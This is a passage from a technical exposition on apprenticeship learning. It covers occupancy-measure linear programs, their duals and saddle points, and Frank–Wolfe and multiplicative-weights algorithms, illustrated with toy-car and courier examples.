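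$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for every }s,\qquad \mu\ge0.$$

The left side is the share of time in state $s$. The right side adds up the ways of getting there, either by starting in $s$ or by arriving from another state-action pair. For the off-road state of the toy car, the equation is

$$\mu(\text{steer})+\mu(\text{grass})=0.9\,\big(0.1\,\mu(\text{fast})+\mu(\text{grass})\big).$$

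Adding the equations over all states shows that the shares sum to one, so this needs no separate constraint.

Linear equations and inequalities define a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) calls it the occupancy polytope. For the toy car, it is a triangle whose corners represent three drivers. One always goes slowly, and the other two always go fast, but one of these steers back off the grass and the other stays on it. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same constraints to restate an ordinary constrained Markov decision process so that its objective and all its limits are also linear.

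The flow constraints would be of little use if they admitted shares that no policy could produce. Syed and colleagues gave a direct proof that they do not. Every solution $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state, and the policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

The proof starts by multiplying the flow constraint of each state by $\pi(a\mid s)$, which turns its left side into $\mu(s,a)$:

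$$\mu(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\mu(s',a')\Big].$$

The true occupancy measure of $\pi$ also satisfies these equations, because the agent can be at a pair only by starting there or by arriving from a previous pair. The equations have only one solution. Syed and colleagues prove this from a property of the coefficient matrix, but there is a shorter proof. The difference $d$ between any two solutions satisfies the equations without the starting term. Taking absolute values and summing over all pairs gives $\sum|d|\le\gamma\sum|d|$, and since $\gamma$ is less than one, $d$ must be zero. So $\mu$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$. The converse holds because summing the equations over actions gives back the flow constraints.

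*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) states the result as a one-to-one match between policies and occupancy measures. Strictly, this holds only if the policy visits every state. A driver who always goes slowly never leaves the road, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for the off-road state. The policy can choose any action there without changing the expected cost.

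The theorem also converts mixed policies into stationary ones. Suppose a mixed policy follows $\pi_j$ with probability $\lambda_j$, and $\mu_j$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi_j$. Each $\mu_j$ satisfies the flow constraints, and so does the weighted average $\sum_j\lambda_j\mu_j$, because the constraints are linear. The stationary policy

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_j\lambda_j\mu_j(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_j\lambda_j\mu_j(s,a')}$$

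therefore has the same expected cost as the mixed policy under every cost function. For Anna and Ben's coin toss, it goes fast on 58% of road steps and steers back on only 15% of off-road steps. The second figure is far below one half because Anna, who never steers back, accounts for most of the time on the grass. The formula weights each driver's habits by how often that driver is in the state, which a plain average of probabilities fails to do.

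Earlier apprenticeship algorithms returned mixed policies. Syed and colleagues wanted stationary policies because they are simpler to describe and behave more naturally. However, converting a mixed policy to a stationary one preserves only averages. When a coin toss picks the policy, in half of all trips the driver never returns from the grass, while under the stationary policy every trip has the same odds.

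### The program of Syed, Bowling and Schapire

With these constraints in place, the apprentice's problem needs only one more variable. Let $\varepsilon$ be a number that the solver may choose, and require every cost difference to be at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\mu,\,\varepsilon}\quad&\varepsilon\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\langle\mu,c_i\rangle-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon,\quad i=1,\dots,k,\\ &\mu\text{ satisfies the flow constraints.}\end{aligned}$$

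For a given $\mu$, the smallest permitted $\varepsilon$ is the largest of the differences, which for the convex class is the worst-case gap. Minimising over $\mu$ as well gives $\alpha^*$, and the formula for $\pi(a\mid s)$ then gives an apprentice policy. Syed and colleagues wrote the program with rewards and maximised a bound $B$ on the learner's advantage, where $B = -\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the units used here.

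The program always has a solution, even when the expert's costs are only estimates, because $\varepsilon$ can be as large as necessary. If each estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the resulting policy has a gap of at most $\alpha^*+2\eta$. One $\eta$ comes from judging the apprentice policy against the estimated limits instead of the true ones, and the other comes from judging the solver's choice against them. The program uses only $k$ numbers from the expert, so the expert's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. Kamoutsi and colleagues point out that it may even depend on the whole history of the process.

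With a single basis cost, the program is an ordinary Markov decision process with a known cost. At the other extreme, each state-action pair has its own basis cost, which equals 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. The gap is then zero only if the learner's share of every pair is no larger than the expert's. Since both sets of shares sum to one, the learner's share must equal the expert's for every pair.

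Other cost classes need only a small change to the program. For the box, the program has a separate variable for each absolute difference and minimises their sum, so it remains linear. For the Euclidean ball, the program is convex, with one curved constraint on the length of the vector of differences.

Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible set. The program has $|S|$ flow equations and $k$ cost constraints, where $|S|$ is the number of states, so at most $|S|+k$ variables are non-zero at a corner. One of these is $\varepsilon$, which leaves at most $|S|+k-1$ state-action pairs with a positive share. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one of these pairs, so there are at most $k-1$ extra actions and the policy randomises in at most $k-1$ states. With 64 basis costs on a grid of 65,536 cells, some optimal apprentice policy randomises in at most 63 cells.

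*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same count for a problem about risk and finds an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) has a version for continuous-time processes. With $N$ constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of $N+1$ stationary policies, and this mixture can be converted into a single stationary policy through its occupancy measure.

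Syed and colleagues timed the program on square grids resembling Abbeel and Ng's. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent to a random cell. The expert was optimal for a randomly drawn reward, and the learner received the expert's exact average for each region. They measured how long each algorithm took to find a policy with at least 95% of the value of the expert's.

The comparison methods were three versions of Syed and Schapire's earlier algorithm, which repeatedly finds the best policy for one set of weights and then adjusts the weights. To find that policy, one version used policy iteration and another used value iteration, the standard methods for a known reward. The third solved a linear program in every round. The table shows running times in seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, averaged over ten trials.

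| Grid | Basis costs | Single linear program | Repeated policy iteration | Repeated value iteration | Repeated linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 1.6 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 90 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 8.6 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 792 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 11.1 | 1,402 | 2,321 | 1,128 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 589 | 1,470 | 1,874 | 29,989 |

On the largest grid, the single program took about 589 seconds and the fastest alternative took about 1,470, or 2.5 times as long. With many basis costs, one for each cell of the 48 × 48 grid, the single program was about a hundred times as fast as the next fastest method, which is the reported advantage of "two orders of magnitude". Its running time barely depended on the number of basis costs, and Syed and colleagues suggest that extra constraints often make a linear program easier to solve.

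The solver's running time also grew much more slowly than its worst-case bound, which is proportional to the problem's size raised to the power 3.5. Going from a 128 × 128 grid to a 256 × 256 grid makes the program four times as large and raises the bound by a factor of 128, but the measured time rose only from 80 to 589 seconds.

These tests favour the linear program in one respect, since every expert was optimal for the true reward. With worse experts in a driving simulator, the slower algorithm found better policies. The linear program also requires a complete table of transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair, or 262,144 variables on the largest grid.

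### What the multipliers mean

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose variables are the Lagrange multipliers of the first. Kamoutsi and colleagues derived the dual of the apprentice's program. Unlike the original program, the dual shows which cost function the apprentice policy is optimal for.

Attach a multiplier $w_i\ge0$ to each cost constraint. For the flow constraint of state $s$, use $u(s)/(1-\gamma)$, where the division keeps $u$ on the same scale as the expected costs. The multiplier $u(s)$ can have either sign because the constraint is an equation. The Lagrangian is then

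$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\varepsilon+\sum_i w_i\big(\langle\mu,c_i\rangle-\rho_{c_i}(\pi_E)-\varepsilon\big)\\&+\sum_s\frac{u(s)}{1-\gamma}\Big[(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\mu(s',a')-\sum_a\mu(s,a)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

Collecting the terms in $\varepsilon$ and in $\mu$, with $c_w=\sum_iw_ic_i$ as before, gives

$$L=\varepsilon\Big(1-\sum_iw_i\Big)+\langle\nu_0,u\rangle-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)+\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\ell(s,a),$$

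$$\ell(s,a)=c_w(s,a)-\frac{u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the dual, the opponent chooses the multipliers first, and the minimising player then picks $\varepsilon$ and any $\mu\ge0$. Because $\varepsilon$ may be any number, positive or negative, the minimising player can push $L$ down without limit unless the bracket next to $\varepsilon$ is zero. The opponent must therefore choose weights that sum to one. Together with $w_i\ge0$, this makes $w$ an allowed weighting in the convex class, and $c_w$ one of its cost functions. The minimising player could also push $L$ down without limit by raising $\mu(s,a)$ wherever $\ell(s,a)$ is negative, so $\ell$ must be non-negative everywhere. What remains is the dual program:

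$$\begin{aligned}\max_{w,\,u}\quad&\langle\nu_0,u\rangle-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&u(s)\le(1-\gamma)\,c_w(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')\quad\text{for every }s,a,\\&w_i\ge0,\quad\textstyle\sum_iw_i=1.\end{aligned}$$

When the weights are fixed, the constraint requires $u(s)$ to be no more than the cost of one step plus the discounted value of $u$ at the next state, whatever the action. Applying the constraint repeatedly at later states shows that $u(s)$ is a lower bound on the expected cost of any policy that starts in $s$. The highest $u$ that satisfies the constraint is the optimal value function $V^*_w$, the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from each state under $c_w$. It satisfies the constraint with equality for the best action in each state, which is the Bellman equation.

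*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026), which concerns models of very large numbers of interacting agents, derives the corresponding result for rewards over a fixed number of steps. There the multipliers are upper bounds on value. It also gives an identity that in the present setting reads

$$\langle\mu,c_w\rangle-\langle\nu_0,u\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\ell(s,a).$$

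The left side is the difference between a policy's cost and the bound from $u$. The right side adds up the "Bellman slack" $\ell$ of the actions that the policy takes. A policy is therefore optimal for $c_w$ if it takes only actions that have zero slack under the optimal value function.

For the toy car and the hesitant expert, the multipliers are 0.076 for slow driving and 0.924 for off-road driving, the same ratio of 1 to 12.1 as before. The value function is 0.076 on the road and 0.161 off it, so starting a trip on the grass instead of the road would raise the lowest possible expected cost by 0.085. Going fast, going slowly and steering back have zero slack, but staying on the grass has positive slack, so the apprentice never does it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the values of the states shadow values, an economist's term for the worth of one more unit of something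 scarce.

Papers differ on which of the two programs they call the primal and which the dual. Syed and colleagues call the program over occupancy measures the dual, as does *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, because textbooks usually start from the value function. Kamoutsi and colleagues call the same program the primal.

Both programs have solutions, so by the duality theorem of linear programming their optimal values are equal. Once $u$ is the optimal value function, the dual maximises

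$$\min_\pi\rho_{c_w}(\pi)-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)$$

over the weights, which is the negative of the expert's smallest shortfall. This is the formula for $\alpha^*$ that followed earlier from the minimax theorem, but here a solver also returns the weights at which the shortfall is smallest.

The equality also holds when the problem is written in terms of policies. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that the Lagrangian of a constrained Markov decision process has no duality gap, even though it is non-concave in the policy. The result for the linear version carries over because policies and occupancy measures give the Lagrangian the same values.

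Ding and colleagues also assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which bounds the multiplier. In terms of costs, the bound is the extra cost of such a policy over the best permitted one, divided by its margin below the limit. For the designer's limit of 0.045 on off-road driving, always going slowly costs 0.545 more than the best permitted policy and has a margin of 0.045, so the bound is 12.1, the same as the multiplier found earlier. A tighter limit leaves less margin, so the bound can grow. The apprentice's program does not need this assumption, because its weights sum to one and none of them can exceed one.

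### The saddle point

Large problems have too many constraints for a solver to handle one by one. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore moved them all into the objective. Their simplification uses the fact that the expert's occupancy measure $\mu_{\pi_E}$ satisfies the flow constraints too. Multiplying those constraints by $u(s)/(1-\gamma)$ and adding them up expresses $\langle\nu_0,u\rangle$ as an average over the expert's state-action pairs. With weights that sum to one, the Lagrangian shrinks to

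$$L(\mu,u,w)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,\ell(s,a),$$

and the best achievable gap is

$$\alpha^*=\min_{\mu}\ \max_{u,\,w}\ L(\mu,u,w).$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over all non-negative shares that sum to one, $u$ over all functions with values between −1 and 1, and $w$ over the weights of the convex class. The expression is linear in $\mu$ for fixed multipliers and linear in the multipliers for fixed $\mu$. The learner can estimate it from samples of the expert's behaviour and the environment's transitions, without a table of probabilities.

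Kamoutsi and colleagues limit $\mu$ and $u$ to shrink the search space and speed up the algorithm. The limits do not change the value of the game, because an occupancy measure already sums to one and the best $u$ is a value function, which lies between −1 and 1 if the basis costs do. But they make the penalty for violating the flow constraints finite, whereas the opponent could previously increase it without bound. This matters when an algorithm stops early or represents $\mu$ and $u$ with only a few parameters.

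At a saddle point, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Kamoutsi and colleagues proved that if the expert is optimal for the true cost, then the expert's occupancy measure, the true weights and the optimal value function for those weights form a saddle point. They also proved that weights $w$ solve the dual exactly when the expert is optimal under $c_w$. Solving the dual is therefore a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its solutions are ambiguous in the same way.

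Junca and Leiva extended this result from weighted averages of basis costs to any convex class. They note that a solver returns an arbitrary member of the set of compatible costs, so they add a criterion for choosing among them.

For a suboptimal expert, Kamoutsi and colleagues proved that every apprentice policy is still optimal for $c_w$, where $w$ is any solution of the dual, and that $u$ is still the optimal value function for that cost. The proof uses only the fact that the primal and dual have the same optimal value, $\alpha^*$. Under $c_w$, the apprentice's cost is at most the expert's plus $\alpha^*$. Because the dual's value is $\alpha^*$, this is also the lowest possible cost, so the apprentice must attain it.

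But the expert is not optimal for $c_w$ unless $\alpha^*$ is zero, and $w$ need not be close to the true weights. The dual picks the weights under which the expert is closest to optimal. For the hesitant driver, the ratio of 12.1 comes from the way the car leaves the road and is not an estimate of how much the driver minds the grass.

Junca and Leiva arrive at the same program from inverse optimisation, which looks for an objective that makes an observed decision optimal. They start by requiring the expert to take only actions with zero slack. No cost in the class can satisfy this requirement if the expert is suboptimal under every one. Minimising the expert's average slack instead, without their penalty for departing from a prior guess, gives the dual program with its sign reversed.

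Although the apprentice is optimal for $c_w$, solving the dual first and then computing a best policy for that cost can fail, as it did for the toy car with one known limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two regions and passes through another on the way. It must spend at least one third of its time in each monitored region and otherwise as much time as possible in the other region. At the optimal multipliers, every region has the same reward, so all policies are equally good and the multipliers can't be used to choose among them.

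They argue that such ties must be common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while a constrained one often requires randomness. If the best constrained policy randomises, it must tie with policies that don't under the weighted reward. The linear program avoids this problem because it returns the occupancy measure itself.

Ho and Ermon remove the ties by adding to the objective a reward for the policy's causal entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so for any given multipliers exactly one occupancy measure is best. In their basic case, the class contains every cost function, so the constraints require the learner to match the expert's occupancy of each state-action pair, and the multiplier on each constraint is the cost of that pair. Solving for the multipliers is inverse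 reinforcement learning, and the best policy for the resulting cost reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With a narrower class, the entropy term shifts the solution towards more random policies. Scaling up every cost in the class weakens this effect.

### A worked example

A courier makes the same delivery at every step and has three routes. The motorway takes no extra time but has a risk of 1. The back road takes 1 unit of extra time and has no risk. The ring road takes 0.2 units of extra time and has a risk of 0.4. The expert tosses a fair coin to choose between the motorway and the back road, so the expert's expected costs are 0.5 for time and 0.5 for risk.

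There is only one state, so the flow constraint just requires the shares of the three routes to sum to one, and the shares are the probabilities of choosing each route. Writing $m$, $b$ and $r$ for the motorway, the back road and the ring road, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{m,b,r,\varepsilon}\quad&\varepsilon\\ \text{subject to}\quad&b+0.2r-0.5\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(time)},\\&m+0.4r-0.5\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(risk)},\\&m+b+r=1,\quad m,b,r\ge0.\end{aligned}$$

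Always taking the ring road beats the expert by 0.3 in time and 0.1 in risk. The smaller advantage determines the gap, so the gap is −0.1. Replacing some ring-road trips with back-road trips reduces risk but increases time. If a policy takes the ring road with probability $r$ and the back road otherwise, its expected time is $1-0.8r$ and its expected risk is $0.4r$. Both equal 1/3 at $r=5/6$, which gives a gap of $1/3-1/2=-1/6$.

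The dual proves that no policy does better. Let $w$ be the weight on time and $1-w$ the weight on risk. The routes then cost $1-w$ for the motorway, $w$ for the back road and $0.4-0.2w$ for the ring road. With a single state, the multiplier $u$ can be at most the smallest of these. The expert's cost is 0.5 whatever the weights, so the dual is

$$\max_{0\le w\le1}\ \min\{1-w,\;w,\;0.4-0.2w\}-0.5.$$

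At small $w$ the back road has the lowest cost, and its cost rises with $w$. At $w=1/3$ the ring road becomes the lowest-cost route, and the minimum cost falls from there. The minimum cost is therefore highest at $w=1/3$, so the multipliers are 1/3 for time and 2/3 for risk, $u$ is 1/3, and the dual value is $1/3-1/2=-1/6$. Since the two programs have the same value, both solutions are optimal.

At these weights, the motorway costs 2/3, while the back road and the ring road each cost 1/3. The motorway's slack of 1/3 explains why the apprentice never uses it. Taking the back road every time would minimize the weighted cost, but it would take 0.5 more time than the expert does, so the gap would be 0.5 instead of −1/6. The weights alone therefore don't determine how to divide trips between the back road and the ring road, and the two cost constraints are needed to fix the split.

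The multipliers also measure how much the gap depends on each of the expert's costs. Lowering the expert's risk from 0.5 to 0.47 would tighten the limit on risk by 0.03 and raise the gap by 2/3 of that, or 0.02, to about −0.147. Lowering the expert's time by 0.03 instead would raise the gap by only 0.01.

Whatever the true weights are, the apprentice's expected cost is 1/3 and the expert's is 1/2, so the apprentice is better by 1/6. The apprentice's policy may not be the best one for those weights. If time and risk matter equally, for example, always taking the ring road has a lower expected cost, 0.3. The learner gives up this possible gain in return for a larger guaranteed improvement over the expert.

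All of this assumes that more time and more risk are bad. Without that assumption, the class must also contain the negatives of both costs, and the program gets two more constraints:

$$0.5-(b+0.2r)\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0.5-(m+0.4r)\le\varepsilon.$$

Now $\varepsilon$ must be at least the absolute value of each difference, so it cannot be negative. Only copying the expert makes it zero, because $\varepsilon=0$ requires both expected costs to be exactly 0.5. Adding the two costs gives $m+b+0.6r=1$, which agrees with $m+b+r=1$ only if $r=0$. The apprentice must therefore split its trips equally between the motorway and the back road and never take the ring road, even though the ring road is faster and safer than the expert's average trip.

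There are now four multipliers, which still sum to one, but the weight on a cost can cancel the weight on its negative. The multipliers solve the dual whenever the net weights on time and risk are equal and no greater than zero. If both net weights are zero, for example with 1/2 on time and 1/2 on its negative, every route has zero cost and every policy is optimal. If both are negative, the courier's cost falls as time or risk increases, at the same rate for each.

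## Algorithms that alternate between the policy and the worst-case cost

A linear program finds the saddle point in a single computation, but it becomes impractical for large problems. Most apprenticeship algorithms approach the saddle point in rounds. In each round, one part of the algorithm, the cost player, picks a cost function under which the learner compares badly with the expert. Another part, the policy player, picks a policy that does well under that cost function. With the cost fixed, the policy player's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve.

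### Regret and the average policy

If each player responded only to the other's latest move, their choices would never converge, as the toy car example showed. At least one player therefore has to take earlier rounds into account, and regret measures how well it does so.

Suppose the game lasts $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the policy has occupancy measure $\mu_t$ and the cost is $c_t$, a member of the class $C$. A player's regret is the difference between its total result and the result of the best single choice, picked in hindsight and kept for all $T$ rounds:

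$$R_\pi=\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t,c_t\rangle-\min_\mu\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu,c_t\rangle,$$

$$R_c=\max_{c\in C}\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t-\mu_{\pi_E},c\rangle-\sum_{t=1}^T\langle\mu_t-\mu_{\pi_E},c_t\rangle.$$

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ whatever the opponent does, so its regret per round tends to zero.

Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the occupancy measures, $\bar\pi$ a policy with that occupancy measure, and $\bar c$ the average of the costs. For a convex class $C$, the two regrets limit the worst-case gap of $\bar\pi$:

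$$\begin{aligned}\delta_C(\bar\pi,\pi_E)&=\max_{c\in C}\frac1T\sum_{t}\langle\mu_t-\mu_{\pi_E},c\rangle\\&=\frac1T\sum_{t}\langle\mu_t-\mu_{\pi_E},c_t\rangle+\frac{R_c}{T}\\&=\min_\mu\langle\mu-\mu_{\pi_E},\bar c\rangle+\frac{R_\pi+R_c}{T}\\&\le\alpha^*+\frac{R_\pi+R_c}{T}.\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. The second and third lines substitute the definitions of the two regrets. The last line holds because $\bar c$ is in the class, and a policy chosen against one known cost can do at least as well as one chosen against the worst cost.

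The averaged policy's gap is thus within $(R_\pi+R_c)/T$ of the best achievable gap. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, prove a version that compares the learner with the expert instead of the best policy, so the bound has zero in place of $\alpha^*$. The bound also includes a term for error in estimating the expert's occupancy measure.

A player that sees the opponent's current move and responds optimally does at least as well in every round as any fixed choice would, so its regret is never positive. Only the other player's regret then matters.

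### A cost chosen against all earlier policies

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of their algorithm, both for weights in the Euclidean unit ball. The first, the max-margin method, keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the cost under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. It then computes the best policy for that cost and adds it to the list. Finding this cost is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest gap. One group is the expert's vector of expected basis costs, and the other contains the vectors of the policies on the list.

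The method stops when the margin is at most $\varepsilon$. For every cost in the ball, the list then contains a policy whose expected cost exceeds the expert's by no more than $\varepsilon$. But different costs may require different policies, and the learner does not know the true cost. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a designer inspect the policies and pick one. With $k$ basis costs, the designer needs to examine at most $k+1$ policies. The program can instead compute the mixture of policies whose expected basis costs come closest to the expert's. The expected cost of this mixed policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every cost in the ball.

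The second version, the projection method, needs no such solver. Write $x_E$ for the expert's vector of expected basis costs and $\bar x$ for that of the learner's current mixture. Each round has three steps:

1. Use the difference $\bar x-x_E$ as the weights, so that a basis cost counts more the further the learner exceeds the expert on it.
2. Compute the best policy for the resulting cost, and its vector $x_t$.
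3. Move $\bar x$ along the line towards $x_t$, stopping at the point closest to $x_E$, and adjust the mixture to match.

Apart from their length, the weights in the first step are the worst-case cost in the ball for the current mixture. The cost player therefore responds optimally to the mixture. Each new policy is an optimal response to that cost, and only the mixture changes gradually.

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions need at most on the order of $(k/\varepsilon^2)\log(k/\varepsilon)$ rounds, with $\varepsilon$ in normalised units. While the distance to the expert is at least $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+\varepsilon^2)}$. With $k=64$ basis costs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.008% per round.

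Their experiments needed far fewer rounds than this suggests. On the 128 × 128 grid, they plotted the distance over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The two versions converged at similar rates, the projection method slightly faster. In the driving simulator, they also ran 30 rounds and then picked one policy by inspection, although the proof of close matching covers only the mixture of policies. For the "nice" style, the chosen policy spent 60% of its time in the right lane, like the demonstrator, and was in collision 0.01% of the time. For the style that aimed at other cars, the chosen policy was in collision about as often as the demonstrator (13% of the time against 12%), but it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, against the demonstrator's 47%.

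### The Frank–Wolfe reading

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) that the projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function $h$ over a convex set. At each step, the algorithm replaces $h$ by its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set that minimises the approximation, and moves part of the way there.

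In apprenticeship learning, the set contains every vector of expected basis costs that a mixed policy can reach, and the function is

$$h(x)=\tfrac12\|x-x_E\|_2^2.$$

The objective's gradient is $x-x_E$, which is the projection method's weight vector, so minimising the linear approximation means finding the best policy for those weights. The feasible set is a polytope with up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, one for each deterministic policy, which makes it impractical to list the corners or project onto the set directly. Frank–Wolfe only has to solve one ordinary Markov decision process per round. Zahavy and colleagues note that the "projection method", despite its name, avoids projecting onto this set.

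*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes the same algorithm as a game. The policy player responds optimally, and the cost player follows the leader, picking the cost that would have been best over all earlier rounds. A "fully corrective" variant recomputes the best mixture of all the policies so far instead of taking one step along a line. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method chooses its mixture this way.

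Known results about Frank–Wolfe then remove the logarithmic factor from Abbeel and Ng's bound. After $t$ rounds the distance to the expert is at most $2D/\sqrt{t+1}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two points in the set. With $k$ basis costs between 0 and 1, $D^2$ is at most $k$, so about $4k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the expert. For 64 basis costs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 25,600 rounds. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, the regions do not overlap and the 64 shares sum to one, so $D^2$ is at most 2 and the bound falls to 800 rounds.

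The earlier courier example shows why progress slows near the solution. With time and risk as coordinates, the expert lies at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the back road at (1, 0) and the motorway at (0, 1). Suppose the learner starts with the ring road at (0.2, 0.4). The cost class is now symmetric, so the learner has to match the expert, which requires it to stop using the ring road. The first round moves the mixture towards the back road, the second towards the motorway, and the rounds keep alternating. Each round shrinks the ring road's probability by a small fraction but never removes it. After 100 rounds the mixture still takes the ring road about 12% of the time.

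Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps", which directly reduce the weight of a policy that no longer belongs in the mixture. With these steps, the squared distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, so the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. To get the courier within 0.001 of the expert, plain Frank–Wolfe needs about 125,000 rounds, whereas the bound with away steps is about 2,300.

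The constant factor depends on the smallest distance between a face of the polytope and the corners outside that face. If this distance is tiny, the guaranteed improvement per round is tiny too. Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound the distance using the properties of the decision process.

The experiments compared the methods on a 5 × 5 grid and in a driving simulator, with ten runs each. Away steps gave a clear advantage in both, even though the program estimated the expected basis costs by simulation and learned its policies approximately. Another variant has a guarantee that holds when the costs are estimated, but the number of simulated trajectories it needs in each round grows with the square of the round number.

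### Gradual weights and optimal policies

In the method of Syed and Schapire for the convex class, the policy player responds optimally in every round, while the cost player learns gradually by multiplicative weights. If $d_{t,i}$ is the learner's excess over the expert on basis cost $i$ in round $t$, the update is

$$w_{t+1,i}\;\propto\;w_{t,i}\,e^{\eta\,d_{t,i}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the weights start out equal. A basis cost gains weight if the learner does worse than the expert on it and loses weight if the learner does better.

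The regret bound has a short proof. Let $W_t=\sum_i\exp(\eta\sum_{s<t}d_{s,i})$ be the sum of the weights before rescaling, so that $W_1=k$. If the basis costs lie between −1 and 1, the excesses lie between −2 and 2, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\ln\sum_iw_{t,i}\,e^{\eta d_{t,i}}\le\eta\sum_iw_{t,i}d_{t,i}+2\eta^2.$$

Adding this up over all rounds bounds $\ln W_{T+1}$ from above. It is also at least $\eta\sum_td_{t,i}$ for every $i$, because a sum of positive terms exceeds each of them. Combining the two bounds and dividing by $\eta$ yields

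$$R_c\le\frac{\ln k}{\eta}+2\eta T.$$

The best step size is $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/(2T)}$, which makes the regret per round at most $\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$. The policy player has no positive regret, so $8\ln k/\varepsilon^2$ rounds bring the averaged policy within $\varepsilon$ of $\alpha^*$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 3,300 rounds with 64 basis costs and only twice as many with 4,096. Syed and Schapire's theorem has the same dependence on $k$ and $\varepsilon$, and improves on the factor of $k\log k$ in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

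Their theorem also allows for imperfect steps. If each policy costs up to $\varepsilon_P$ more than the best one, and the estimates of its expected basis costs are off by up to $\varepsilon_F$, the guarantee weakens by $\varepsilon_P+2\varepsilon_F$.

The algorithm returns a mixed policy that picks one of the $T$ policies uniformly at random. Syed and Schapire note that at least one of these policies must satisfy the guarantee on its own, since they cannot all be worse than their average. But identifying that policy requires knowing the true cost, as it does with Abbeel and Ng's list. Syed and colleagues instead averaged the policies' occupancy measures and computed a single stationary policy from that average.

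They also compared multiplicative weights with their linear program in a driving simulator. Each of three experts was optimal for one basis reward (speed, avoiding collisions or staying on the road) and mediocre for the other two. The table shows how much lower each learner's expected cost was than the expert's, averaged over 10,000 random choices of the true weights and converted to normalised costs.

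| Expert optimal for | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.158 | 0.059 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.244 | 0.094 |
| Staying on the road | 0.225 | 0.063 |

Here both methods guarantee only that the learner will do no worse than the expert, since each expert is optimal for one cost in the class. Syed and colleagues describe the linear program's weaker results as a failure to break ties among policies that meet this guarantee. Multiplicative weights probably does better because its weights never reach zero, so every policy in the mixture is optimal for a cost that gives some weight to speed, collisions and leaving the road. The linear program's objective, however, is unaffected by improvements that do not change the largest difference.

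### Why the average settles and the latest policy does not

The courier with the one-sided class shows how the average behaves. Let the cost player start with equal weights on time and risk and use $\eta=0.1$. The ring road is the best response as long as the weight on time is above 1/3, and below that the back road is. (The motorway would be best only above 3/4.)

In the first 35 rounds the courier takes the ring road. It beats the expert by 0.3 on time but by only 0.1 on risk, so weight slowly shifts from time to risk. By the start of round 36 the weight on time has fallen to 0.332, and the back road becomes the best response. The back road takes much more time than the expert does, so one round on it raises the weight on time to 0.354. Five rounds on the ring road then lower the weight to 0.332 again. From then on the courier repeats this cycle of one back-road trip and five ring-road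 trips.

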